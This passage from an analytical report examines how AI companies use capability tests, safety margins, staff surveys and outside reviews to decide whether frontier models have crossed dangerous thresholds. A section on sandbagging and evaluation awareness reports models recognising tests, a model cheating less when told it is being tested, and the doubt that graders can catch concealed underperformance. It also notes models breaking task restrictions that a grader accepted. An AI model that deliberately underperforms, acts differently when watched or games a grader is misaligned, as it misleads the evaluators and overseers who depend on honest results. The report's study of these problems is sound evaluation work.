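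In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it deliberately keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although this understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

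A fixed token limit is a reasonable way to compare models over time if they use extra tokens about equally well. It is a poor basis for ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold, because someone misusing the model doesn't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens. To measure the strongest models without a limit, evaluators need harder tasks, which AISI is developing.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

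Even when testers do everything right, a model may score low because it deliberately underperforms. Researchers call this sandbagging. A related concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could try harder, but it could also hold back on dangerous tasks and so appear safer than it is, an error that more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct.

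According to recent reports, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI observed more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Anthropic looked for it in its models' internal states during automated behaviour audits. Recognition of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

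*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned a test of behaviour. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The author calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not ability. Still, it shows that telling a model about a test can greatly change its behaviour.

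Evidence that models hide dangerous abilities is much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worried that this might be sandbagging, though mostly out of a general concern about sandbagging. A small drop could easily have an innocent cause. Writing about Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

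Developers support the claim that sandbagging is rare by reviewing test transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance or for considering it. The biology sample is large enough to be informative. To lower its biology scores by 5 points, the model would have had to deliberately fail at least 5% of its attempts, so a random sample of 500 should contain about 25 of them.

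The sample size doesn't help if the grader cannot recognise these attempts. Anthropic ran a similar check on 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6, and thought a model was unlikely to hold back without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will stay true and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's own work partly supports this doubt. It examined the internal states of an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model seemed to regard a situation as a test without saying so. The model behaved well in those cases, but a grader could not have detected this from the transcript alone.

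These audits make large, careless sandbagging unlikely in the models they covered. They are weaker evidence against sandbagging by a model that can conceal its reasons, and a company cannot assume that an audit of one model applies to its successor.

### What real misusers could obtain

Maximal elicitation can overstate the danger from ordinary misusers. Most of them have no engineers to build tools for them and nobody to tell them which of 999 answers is right. In support of this view, Anthropic found in the Mythos 5.1 trials that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. If a threshold describes help for novices, a result that only specialists can achieve is a poor estimate of what novices would get.

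On AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. An operator may also be able to afford many failed attempts. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average.

The value of extra attempts depends on how easily someone misusing a model can tell success from failure. An attacker can often see at once whether hacking software works, so test results obtained with feedback on each attempt may be fairly realistic for cyberattacks. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, in which case results from the same number of attempts on a computer would overstate what a person could do.

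McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets. The high end shows what well-resourced actors might achieve, and the low end is more relevant to people with little money. A company can then use the part of the range that fits its threshold. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers attacks that a model carries out without a human, so the user's skill hardly matters and the company should use the high end. For a threshold about help to novices, the company should test users who have ordinary skills and give them a generous token budget.

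The choice also has to remain valid for as long as the model is available. AISI expects more people to be able to afford large budgets as token prices fall, and users may discover better prompts and tools after release. A company that tests only what a typical misuser can do today will have to repeat the test later or allow a safety margin for these improvements.

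## Detecting a crossing: error rates, safety margins and the default when a test cannot tell

A company that uses a test score to rule out a capability threshold relies on a short argument:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would reach the cut score if it performed at its best.
2. The testers obtained the model's best performance.
3. The model scored below the cut score.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous ability.

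The fourth statement follows from the first three. Score compression can undermine different parts of the argument, depending on whether scores bunch above or below the cutoff.

### Where the rule-out argument fails

The link between the test and the danger is often the hardest part to defend. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model might cause harm by a route the testers never considered. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss, yet could still fail a test on known laboratory procedures.

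Flaws in the test can break the same link. If wrong answer keys cap scores at 84%, no model can reach a cut score of 90%, however dangerous it is. A gap in difficulty has a similar effect. On the earlier test with 20 easy questions and 10 very hard ones, where scores bunch at 20, every current model would fall below a cut score of 25, even a dangerous one.

Barnett and Thiergart also give an example of weak elicitation. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. After a project called Naptime gave it better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

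Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because no principled method shows that elicitation is complete. For human misuse, however, a company has to show only that its testers get at least as much from the model as attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, since testers can fine-tune the model and use versions that don't refuse, but they doubt that current tests achieve it. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model. The advantage also doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had drawn out. Samadi (2026) notes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI's own framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

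When a model saturates a test, evaluators can no longer argue that it is below the threshold because it scored below the cut. Saturation doesn't prove that the model crossed the threshold, because many harmless models may also reach the cut score. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it treated being unable to rule out a crossing and confirming one as separate findings. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. After 25 more days and further tests, OpenAI judged that the model had reached it.

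### How often a test gets it wrong

A test can miss a model that has crossed the threshold or flag one that hasn't. Suppose the threshold is at ability 4 on the scale from the earlier examples, with a safe model at 3.5 and a dangerous one at 4.5. Each model takes a test of 100 equally hard items, and the company raises an alarm if its score reaches a set number.

| Item difficulty | Alarm at | Dangerous model missed | Safe model flagged |
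|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 correct | 67% | 5% |
| 0 | 99 correct | 30% | 21% |
| 0 | 98 correct | 10% | 44% |
| 0 | 97 correct | 2% | 66% |
| 4 | 50 correct | under 1% | under 1% |

The two tests are equally long and differ only in the difficulty of their items. On the easy items, the dangerous model averages 98.9 correct answers and the safe one 97.1. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models, and no threshold keeps both errors low. On the items of difficulty 4, the averages are 62 and 38, so a threshold of 50 separates the two models almost perfectly.

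The conclusion the company should draw from a result also depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose its staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. With the easy test's alarm set at 99, a lower score reduces that chance only to 4%, and an alarm raises it to 27%. With the harder items, a score below the cut reduces it to less than 0.1%, and an alarm raises it above 90%.

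An almost saturated test is still somewhat useful. Suppose that missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cutoff on the easy test is then 98, and the expected loss is about a third lower than if the company treated every model as dangerous. The harder test would cut that loss by about 98%.

Even the harder test is reliable only for models that are clearly on one side of the threshold. It would miss a model at 4.1 about 27% of the time. It also depends on good elicitation. If poor tools lowered the ability of the model at 4.5 by one unit, it would perform like the safe model, and the test would miss it more than 99% of the time. A company therefore has to set its alarm some way below the level it considers dangerous.

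### How exam boards set cut scores

Professional exam boards have long had to decide how many correct answers a nurse or an accountant needs to pass. Many use a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Each expert's estimates are added up to give a cut score, and the board averages these scores across the panel. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates performed.

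In the bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, the board arranges the items from easiest to hardest by fitted difficulty. Each expert then places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set value, often two-thirds. In the Rasch model, a candidate with a two-thirds chance of success on an item has an ability ln 2, or about 0.7, units above the item's difficulty. A bookmark at an item of difficulty 3.3 therefore puts the cut at ability 4. If the set value were one-half, the same bookmark would put the cut at 3.3.

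For a capability threshold, the borderline candidate is a model that can only just do what the policy describes. A company could ask a panel of virologists or security researchers to picture such a model and estimate how it would do on each test item. This would be better than choosing a round number, because the reasoning would be on record and the spread of the experts' estimates would show how uncertain the cut score is.

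However, the experts would have much less experience to draw on than an exam panel. Nursing examiners have met many borderline nurses, but no one can observe a borderline model before one exists. The experts would probably imagine a person with the same skill, but the items that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for language models. The bookmark method has another problem, because items that no model has solved have no reliable difficulty estimate, and those are often the items closest to the threshold.

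A saturated test also magnifies the effect of the panel's mistakes. Suppose the threshold is at ability 4 and the panel sets the cut score two points too low. On 100 items of difficulty 4, the cut would be 48 instead of 50, which lowers the corresponding ability by 0.08 units. On 100 items of difficulty 0, the cut would be 96.2 instead of 98.2, which lowers the corresponding ability by almost 0.8 units.

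Exam boards sometimes shift a cut score to guard against the more harmful error. A board that worries about unsafe nurses raises the passing mark to avoid passing someone who should have failed. In a test for dangerous ability, the more harmful error is missing a capable model, so the same reasoning calls for a lower cut score.

### The size of the safety margin

The necessary safety margin follows from the ways in which a test result can fall short of what a model will be able to do before the company tests again. Let T be the ability believed to be dangerous and M the ability that the test measured. The obtainable ability is higher than M by the elicitation gap, E. Chance may also have lowered the result. If s is the standard error, adding 1.64s limits the risk of underestimating the model for this reason to about one in 20. Finally, G is the growth in ability before the next test, from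 new training or from better tools. The company can rule out the threshold for the whole period only if

M + E + 1.64s + G < T

The highest acceptable result is therefore T minus a safety margin of E + 1.64s + G. The elicitation gap (E) and growth (G) both increase the margin, so a company cannot expect them to cancel out. Both are also uncertain, which is a reason to use high estimates.

On a time-horizon scale, these terms combine by multiplication. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. The table shows the longest measured horizon that would let the company rule out that danger. It uses the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and the factor of two that Kwa gave for the historical measurement error. The sevenfold elicitation gap is the increase AISI obtained on hacking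 tasks by raising the token budget.

| Case | Elicitation gap | Measurement error | Growth | Highest safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | ×2 | ×2 | ×3.2 | 13 hours |
| Tests every three months | ×2 | ×2 | ×1.8 | 22 hours |
| Every six months, progress twice as fast | ×2 | ×2 | ×10 | 4 hours |
| Every six months, larger elicitation gap | ×7 | ×2 | ×3.2 | 4 hours |

The best public models, with horizons of up to 27 hours, are above all four limits, although 27 hours is only a sixth of the assumed danger level of 160 hours. That level is invented for the example, and a real company rarely knows where on such a scale danger begins. But the example shows that a model can score far below a danger level and still be over the limit once a company allows for everything that could close the gap.

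The growth term is uncertain even for the company training the models. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that interval, six months between tests would bring as much progress as 8 to 18 months did before. A company can reduce the growth term more easily than the others by testing more often.

A larger margin makes tests saturate sooner. With a margin of two units, the company needs items two units easier than the danger level, and models will score near the maximum on such a test long before they become dangerous. The company then needs a second test with harder items, or it cannot follow up on the early warning.

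Every margin also depends on warning signs appearing before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The warning sign and the dangerous ability may be closer together than expected, so that a model reaches both between two tests. Or they may appear at once because they have a common cause, such as a new training method. More frequent testing helps in the first case but does little in the second.

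### What policies promise about margins and intervals

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. With a new assessment at every fourfold increase, growth between tests could use up a factor of four, leaving a factor of 1.5 for elicitation and measurement error together.

Anthropic found that it couldn't apply this rule well. In a review of its first year, it disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. One round of testing had also finished three days late. In October 2024, the company dropped the sixfold figure and asked instead for informal estimates of how further progress would affect results. It also extended the interval for counting improvements made after training from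 three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

The reasons are plausible, but both changes weakened the protection. If nobody can estimate the right buffer, it could as easily be larger than six as smaller, so uncertainty doesn't justify having no number. The case for longer intervals between tests is stronger, because a rushed test has a larger elicitation gap. Under the formula, moving from three months to six helps if the extra time reduces the elicitation gap by more than the additional growth. At the current doubling time, the gap would have to shrink by a factor of about 1.8.

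Anthropic's current policy sets no numerical margin. The company acknowledges in it that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its risk reports may be six months apart, and each may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A reader could therefore be relying on a seven-month-old assessment, which is long enough for time horizons to grow almost fourfold. The policy reduces this risk by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

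Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had commitments on how often to test and seven on eliciting a model's full ability. OpenAI's policy covers one part of the margin, the case where a model underperforms on purpose. The company must then either find a way to elicit the model's full ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on what it would have scored. The policy doesn't explain how to calculate that bound.

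### How small steps can cross a threshold

A company may also clear a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. If the earlier model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the new one seems safe too. But small gains add up over successive models, so a company can make a series of reasonable comparisons and still clear a model that has crossed the threshold.

Suppose a company has thoroughly tested a model of ability 2 and found it safe. The threshold is at ability 4, and each new release raises ability by 0.4. The company gives each release the test of 100 items of difficulty 0, and reopens the full assessment only if the score rises by at least five points. The table shows average scores, with gains calculated before rounding.

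| Model | Ability | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.0 | 88.1 | | |
| Release 1 | 2.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Release 2 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Release 3 | 3.2 | 96.1 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Release 4 | 3.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Release 5 | 4.0 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Release 6 | 4.4 | 98.8 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

No release gains five points on its predecessor, so the company never reopens the assessment, even after release 6 passes the threshold. Progress also seems to be slowing, which would reassure anyone who looked only at the latest gains. Statistical tests wouldn't help, because each gain over the previous model is smaller than the sampling error of the comparison.

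If the company had compared every release with the first model, the second release would have triggered a full assessment while its ability was still 1.2 units below the threshold. The gap between the first model and release 6 is about three times its sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic once used a fixed reference of this kind. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under the current policy, the capability level that triggers a new analysis can rise each time the company publicly analyses a model's risks, even in the system card released with the model.

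The regular risk reports partly make up for this, since Anthropic must use them to assess the absolute level of remaining risk and not just the change since the last model. But if Anthropic bases that assessment mainly on a comparison with the previous model, the chain of model-to-model comparisons continues.

OpenAI's thresholds use fixed baselines of 2021 for biological weapons and 2024 for AI research. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's tools, people who already had a capable assistant would seem to gain little from a slightly better one.

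Fixed references have limits too. In the example, no model can gain more than 11.9 points on the first one, so a trigger of 12 points would never go off. A reference based on past conditions also becomes harder to reproduce over time. A company that wants to know how its researchers would perform with only the tools of 2024 has to take away software they use every day or rely on their memory.

### Three responses when a test cannot tell

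If a company cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold, it still has to make a decision under its policy. It can apply the safeguards as a precaution, rely on the judgement of its staff, or change the threshold.

The case for precaution depends on the relative harm of the two errors. If a missed crossing does r times as much harm as a false alarm, and safeguards would prevent that harm, the company should apply them whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 20, that is about 5%. In the earlier example, staff put the chance at 10% before testing, so they would still have good reason to apply safeguards after an uninformative test. A precautionary default also gives the company a motive to build better tests, because only a better test would let it drop safeguards it doesn't need.

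OpenAI took this approach with Astra. It tightened security and paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet the new requirements. Such precautions can be expensive. Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Safeguards can also block legitimate users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems.

A precautionary default is much more disruptive if the policy requires a halt. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such a rule, combined with a precautionary default, would let an uninformative test stop a company's development. That would be justified if the danger were great enough, but it would also put heavy pressure on staff to find that the test was informative. Precaution works best when the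 safeguards are ready in advance and the company can lift them if better evidence arrives.

Judgement lets a company use evidence that no test captures, including what its staff observe when they work with a model. It can also prevent needless safeguards when a model has saturated a test but plainly fails at real work. But outsiders can hardly check the result, and the people who judge often have a stake in it.

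METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions framed the issue poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of any public reports of such automation supported it.

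The case shows the value of an outside reviewer with separate evidence. It isn't an argument against judgement in general, because METR's acceptance also rested on judgement. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that the company has found to be over its threshold for AI research and the public version omits important information. A mistaken finding that no model has crossed the threshold would therefore also remove the requirement to have that finding checked. Anthropic can still invite reviewers, as it did with METR, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, can demand a review.

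Informed people can also reach different judgements from much the same facts. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Days later, the company made its own determination, based on expected future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold but, as Zinner points out, called that assessment uncertain.

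Redefining a threshold is sometimes the right response. Companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had seen the models they would apply to, and some described the wrong thing. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024, the company concluded that the specified level of this ability didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. The EU's Code of Practice requires a form of redefinition, since a company must add another risk tier when a model reaches its top one.

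The danger is that a company changes a threshold because a model is about to reach it. Anthropic revised the definition of its AI research threshold in April and July 2026, explaining that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic argued that progress in such cases might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic publishes a record of every change, so outsiders can at least see whether the threshold has become easier or harder to meet.

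A redefined threshold is easier to trust if the company announces it before testing the next model and applies the old definition to models it has already tested. Otherwise, the company can change the definition after an inconclusive test and report that the model did not cross the threshold.

The choice is less stark if a policy has several levels. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter versions of the same safeguards. A company could then respond to an uninformative test with safeguards light enough to tolerate if they prove unnecessary, and reserve a pause for cases with stronger evidence. The lower thresholds would need their own tests, but those could use easier items, for which models above and below the threshold already exist.

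## Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's decisions on automated AI research are the fullest public record of a company running out of tests hard enough for its models. Until late 2025, it relied mainly on task scores to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Over the next year, most of the tasks became too easy for its models, the company turned to a survey of its own staff, and it then adopted a threshold based on the speed of AI progress.

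### The task suites

Anthropic originally set the threshold at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model against theft and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A lower checkpoint covered software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

Anthropic used automated tasks to rule out that Claude Opus 4 and other models before Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold. In one suite, the model has to improve machine-learning code. Experts wrote reference solutions for most of these tasks, and Anthropic estimates how many hours of expert work various scores represent. Another suite contains scaled-down versions of Anthropic staff's past research projects. Its cut score of 0.6 is deliberately conservative, because a score below 0.6 would show that a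 model couldn't do the job, while a higher score would only call for a closer look.

The table compares results Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with those it published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Many of the figures are a model's best result over repeated attempts.

| Test | Cut score | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 100× | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental setup) |
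| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Building tools that help a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

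Opus 4.5 had already passed five of the seven cut scores. Anthropic found it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" them. That describes the research projects fairly, but the model's result on language-model training was four times the cut score.

Scores on several of these tests barely changed between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. The best result on the text-based task was identical, although the average rose well above the cut score for the first time. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the forecasting and compiler tests, the only two that neither model had passed. Meanwhile, METR's estimate of the models' time horizon rose from under five hours to about twelve, though with wide uncertainty intervals. Someone relying on the two tests that still left room for higher scores would have concluded that progress had stopped.

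The checkpoint test had a similar problem. It uses 45 of the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, and a model passes if it solves more than half of them on average. Opus 4.5 solved 21 and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.2. Flawed tasks, like those OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark, may have lowered both scores. The result mattered little because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the checkpoint.

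Opus 4.6's result on the chip-code test depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about eight hours to reach a 200× speed-up and about 40 hours to reach 300×. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour level, and 427× with the experimental one, well past the 40-hour level. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools limited the model more than its underlying ability did.

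High scores could also mislead. Anthropic stopped using two restricted versions of the same test because its models often broke the restrictions and the grader accepted the results, so the scores had come to measure willingness to break rules as well as skill.

### From task scores to a staff survey

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added a survey to the task scores. Eighteen technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool Claude Code, each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research work. To rule out the threshold, Anthropic required that fewer than half of the participants believe the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and that their median estimate of its boost to productivity be below threefold.

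None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold. Two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was that the model doubled productivity.

The majority rule was too lenient for ruling out the threshold. Anthropic could have ruled it out even if eight of the 18 participants had said the model could do a junior researcher's whole job. A cut score for ruling out a danger should be low enough that a dangerous model is very unlikely to fall below it. Anthropic chose the 0.6 for its research projects on that basis, but a majority vote doesn't meet that standard. If eight experienced users think a model can replace a colleague, the company needs to find out whether they are right, even if they are outnumbered.

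By February 2026, the survey had become the main evidence. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, so they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It asked 16 staff whether the model, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic set no rule in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most kinds of work.

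Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought such a replacement was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five because several had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

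In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already reach the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. This is hard to reconcile with a count of zero, since the survey question allowed for better scaffolding.

Participants in the two surveys also differed too much for the results to show how the models had changed. For the second survey, Anthropic had recruited beyond its heaviest users. The mean estimate of extra productivity fell from 220% to 152%, while the median stayed at 100%. A weaker model could explain the lower mean, but so could less enthusiastic respondents. Anthropic could have linked the two surveys by asking some of the same people again.

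### What METR found in the survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. Its most damaging finding is that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16.

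Score compression also affected the survey Anthropic used to replace tests that no longer distinguished between strong models. The survey's answer options couldn't distinguish a negligible risk from one of nearly 50%. Anthropic nevertheless used the result in its risk report to argue that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

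The survey's framing favored ruling out the threshold. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level it was meant to help rule in or out. The label on the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, but thought the label might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

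Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. If one of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the mistake would have gone unnoticed. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The accurate result was therefore 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

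Even a true count of zero out of 16 would have been weak evidence, because it is consistent with up to 17% of similar staff believing that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If all five original answers had stood, the share would have been 31%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 59%.

METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because of its trials of developers' productivity. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but a survey still can't show whether its respondents are making a similar mistake.

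In a review published in May, three months after the model's release, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including months of public use. The evidence from public use was not available to anyone deciding in February whether to release the model.

Anthropic had some better evidence than the survey. Its records of real work with Opus 4.6 included a significant number of research tasks that the model failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are informative because a drop-in replacement for such a researcher would have to do those tasks. In the system card, the document it publishes about each new model, Anthropic also acknowledged that its case that the model had not crossed the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It considered it highly probable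 that models in the near future could cross the threshold. As a precaution, it prepared the sabotage risk report that a crossing would have required.

### A threshold on the pace of progress

METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher. For example, models might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. A company could then truthfully rule out full automation even though the danger it was worried about had already arrived. METR was therefore unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

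Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for automated AI research based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold isn't tied to any particular task, so it doesn't become obsolete when models master a set of tasks.

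Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to Cotra. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter equally in a standard economic model, labour must speed up ninefold, the square of three, for algorithms to improve three times as fast.

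With L as the speed-up in labour, these assumptions give:

pace = (1 + √L) / 2

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 2× |
| 25× | 3× |
| 81× | 5× |

The figures are rough because they depend on how much algorithms are assumed to contribute. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would take a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra settles on about tenfold and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. People estimate such effects poorly, so the agreement between these two figures offers limited reassurance.

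The table shows that the staff surveys would have been of little use for the new threshold, because a median estimate of doubled productivity, even if correct, would correspond to a pace of only 1.2. The table also shows that the new measure compresses differences in automation. An increase in labour speed from four to nine times would greatly change how research is done, but it raises the pace only from 1.5 to 2.

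### The dispute over the doubling

By August 2026, Anthropic's models were writing a "large majority" of the code in its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company acknowledged in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, but not by the doubling specified in the company's policy. The company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

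Outside reviewers from METR then got an unusually close look at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, three days after Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

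| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's securities filing | Threshold may soon be met; no current model judged to be over it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold; risk low |
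| 5 November | METR's own assessment | Pace about 2, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met, based on expected models and the overall rate of progress |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz, who had not expected anyone to find METR's result surprising. Many had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

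Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while the policy compares current progress with past progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and the current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still deny that AI had doubled the pace of research.

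Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, compared current progress with past progress and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This comparison fits the policy's wording better, because the threshold is a doubled pace of progress that automation need only plausibly explain.

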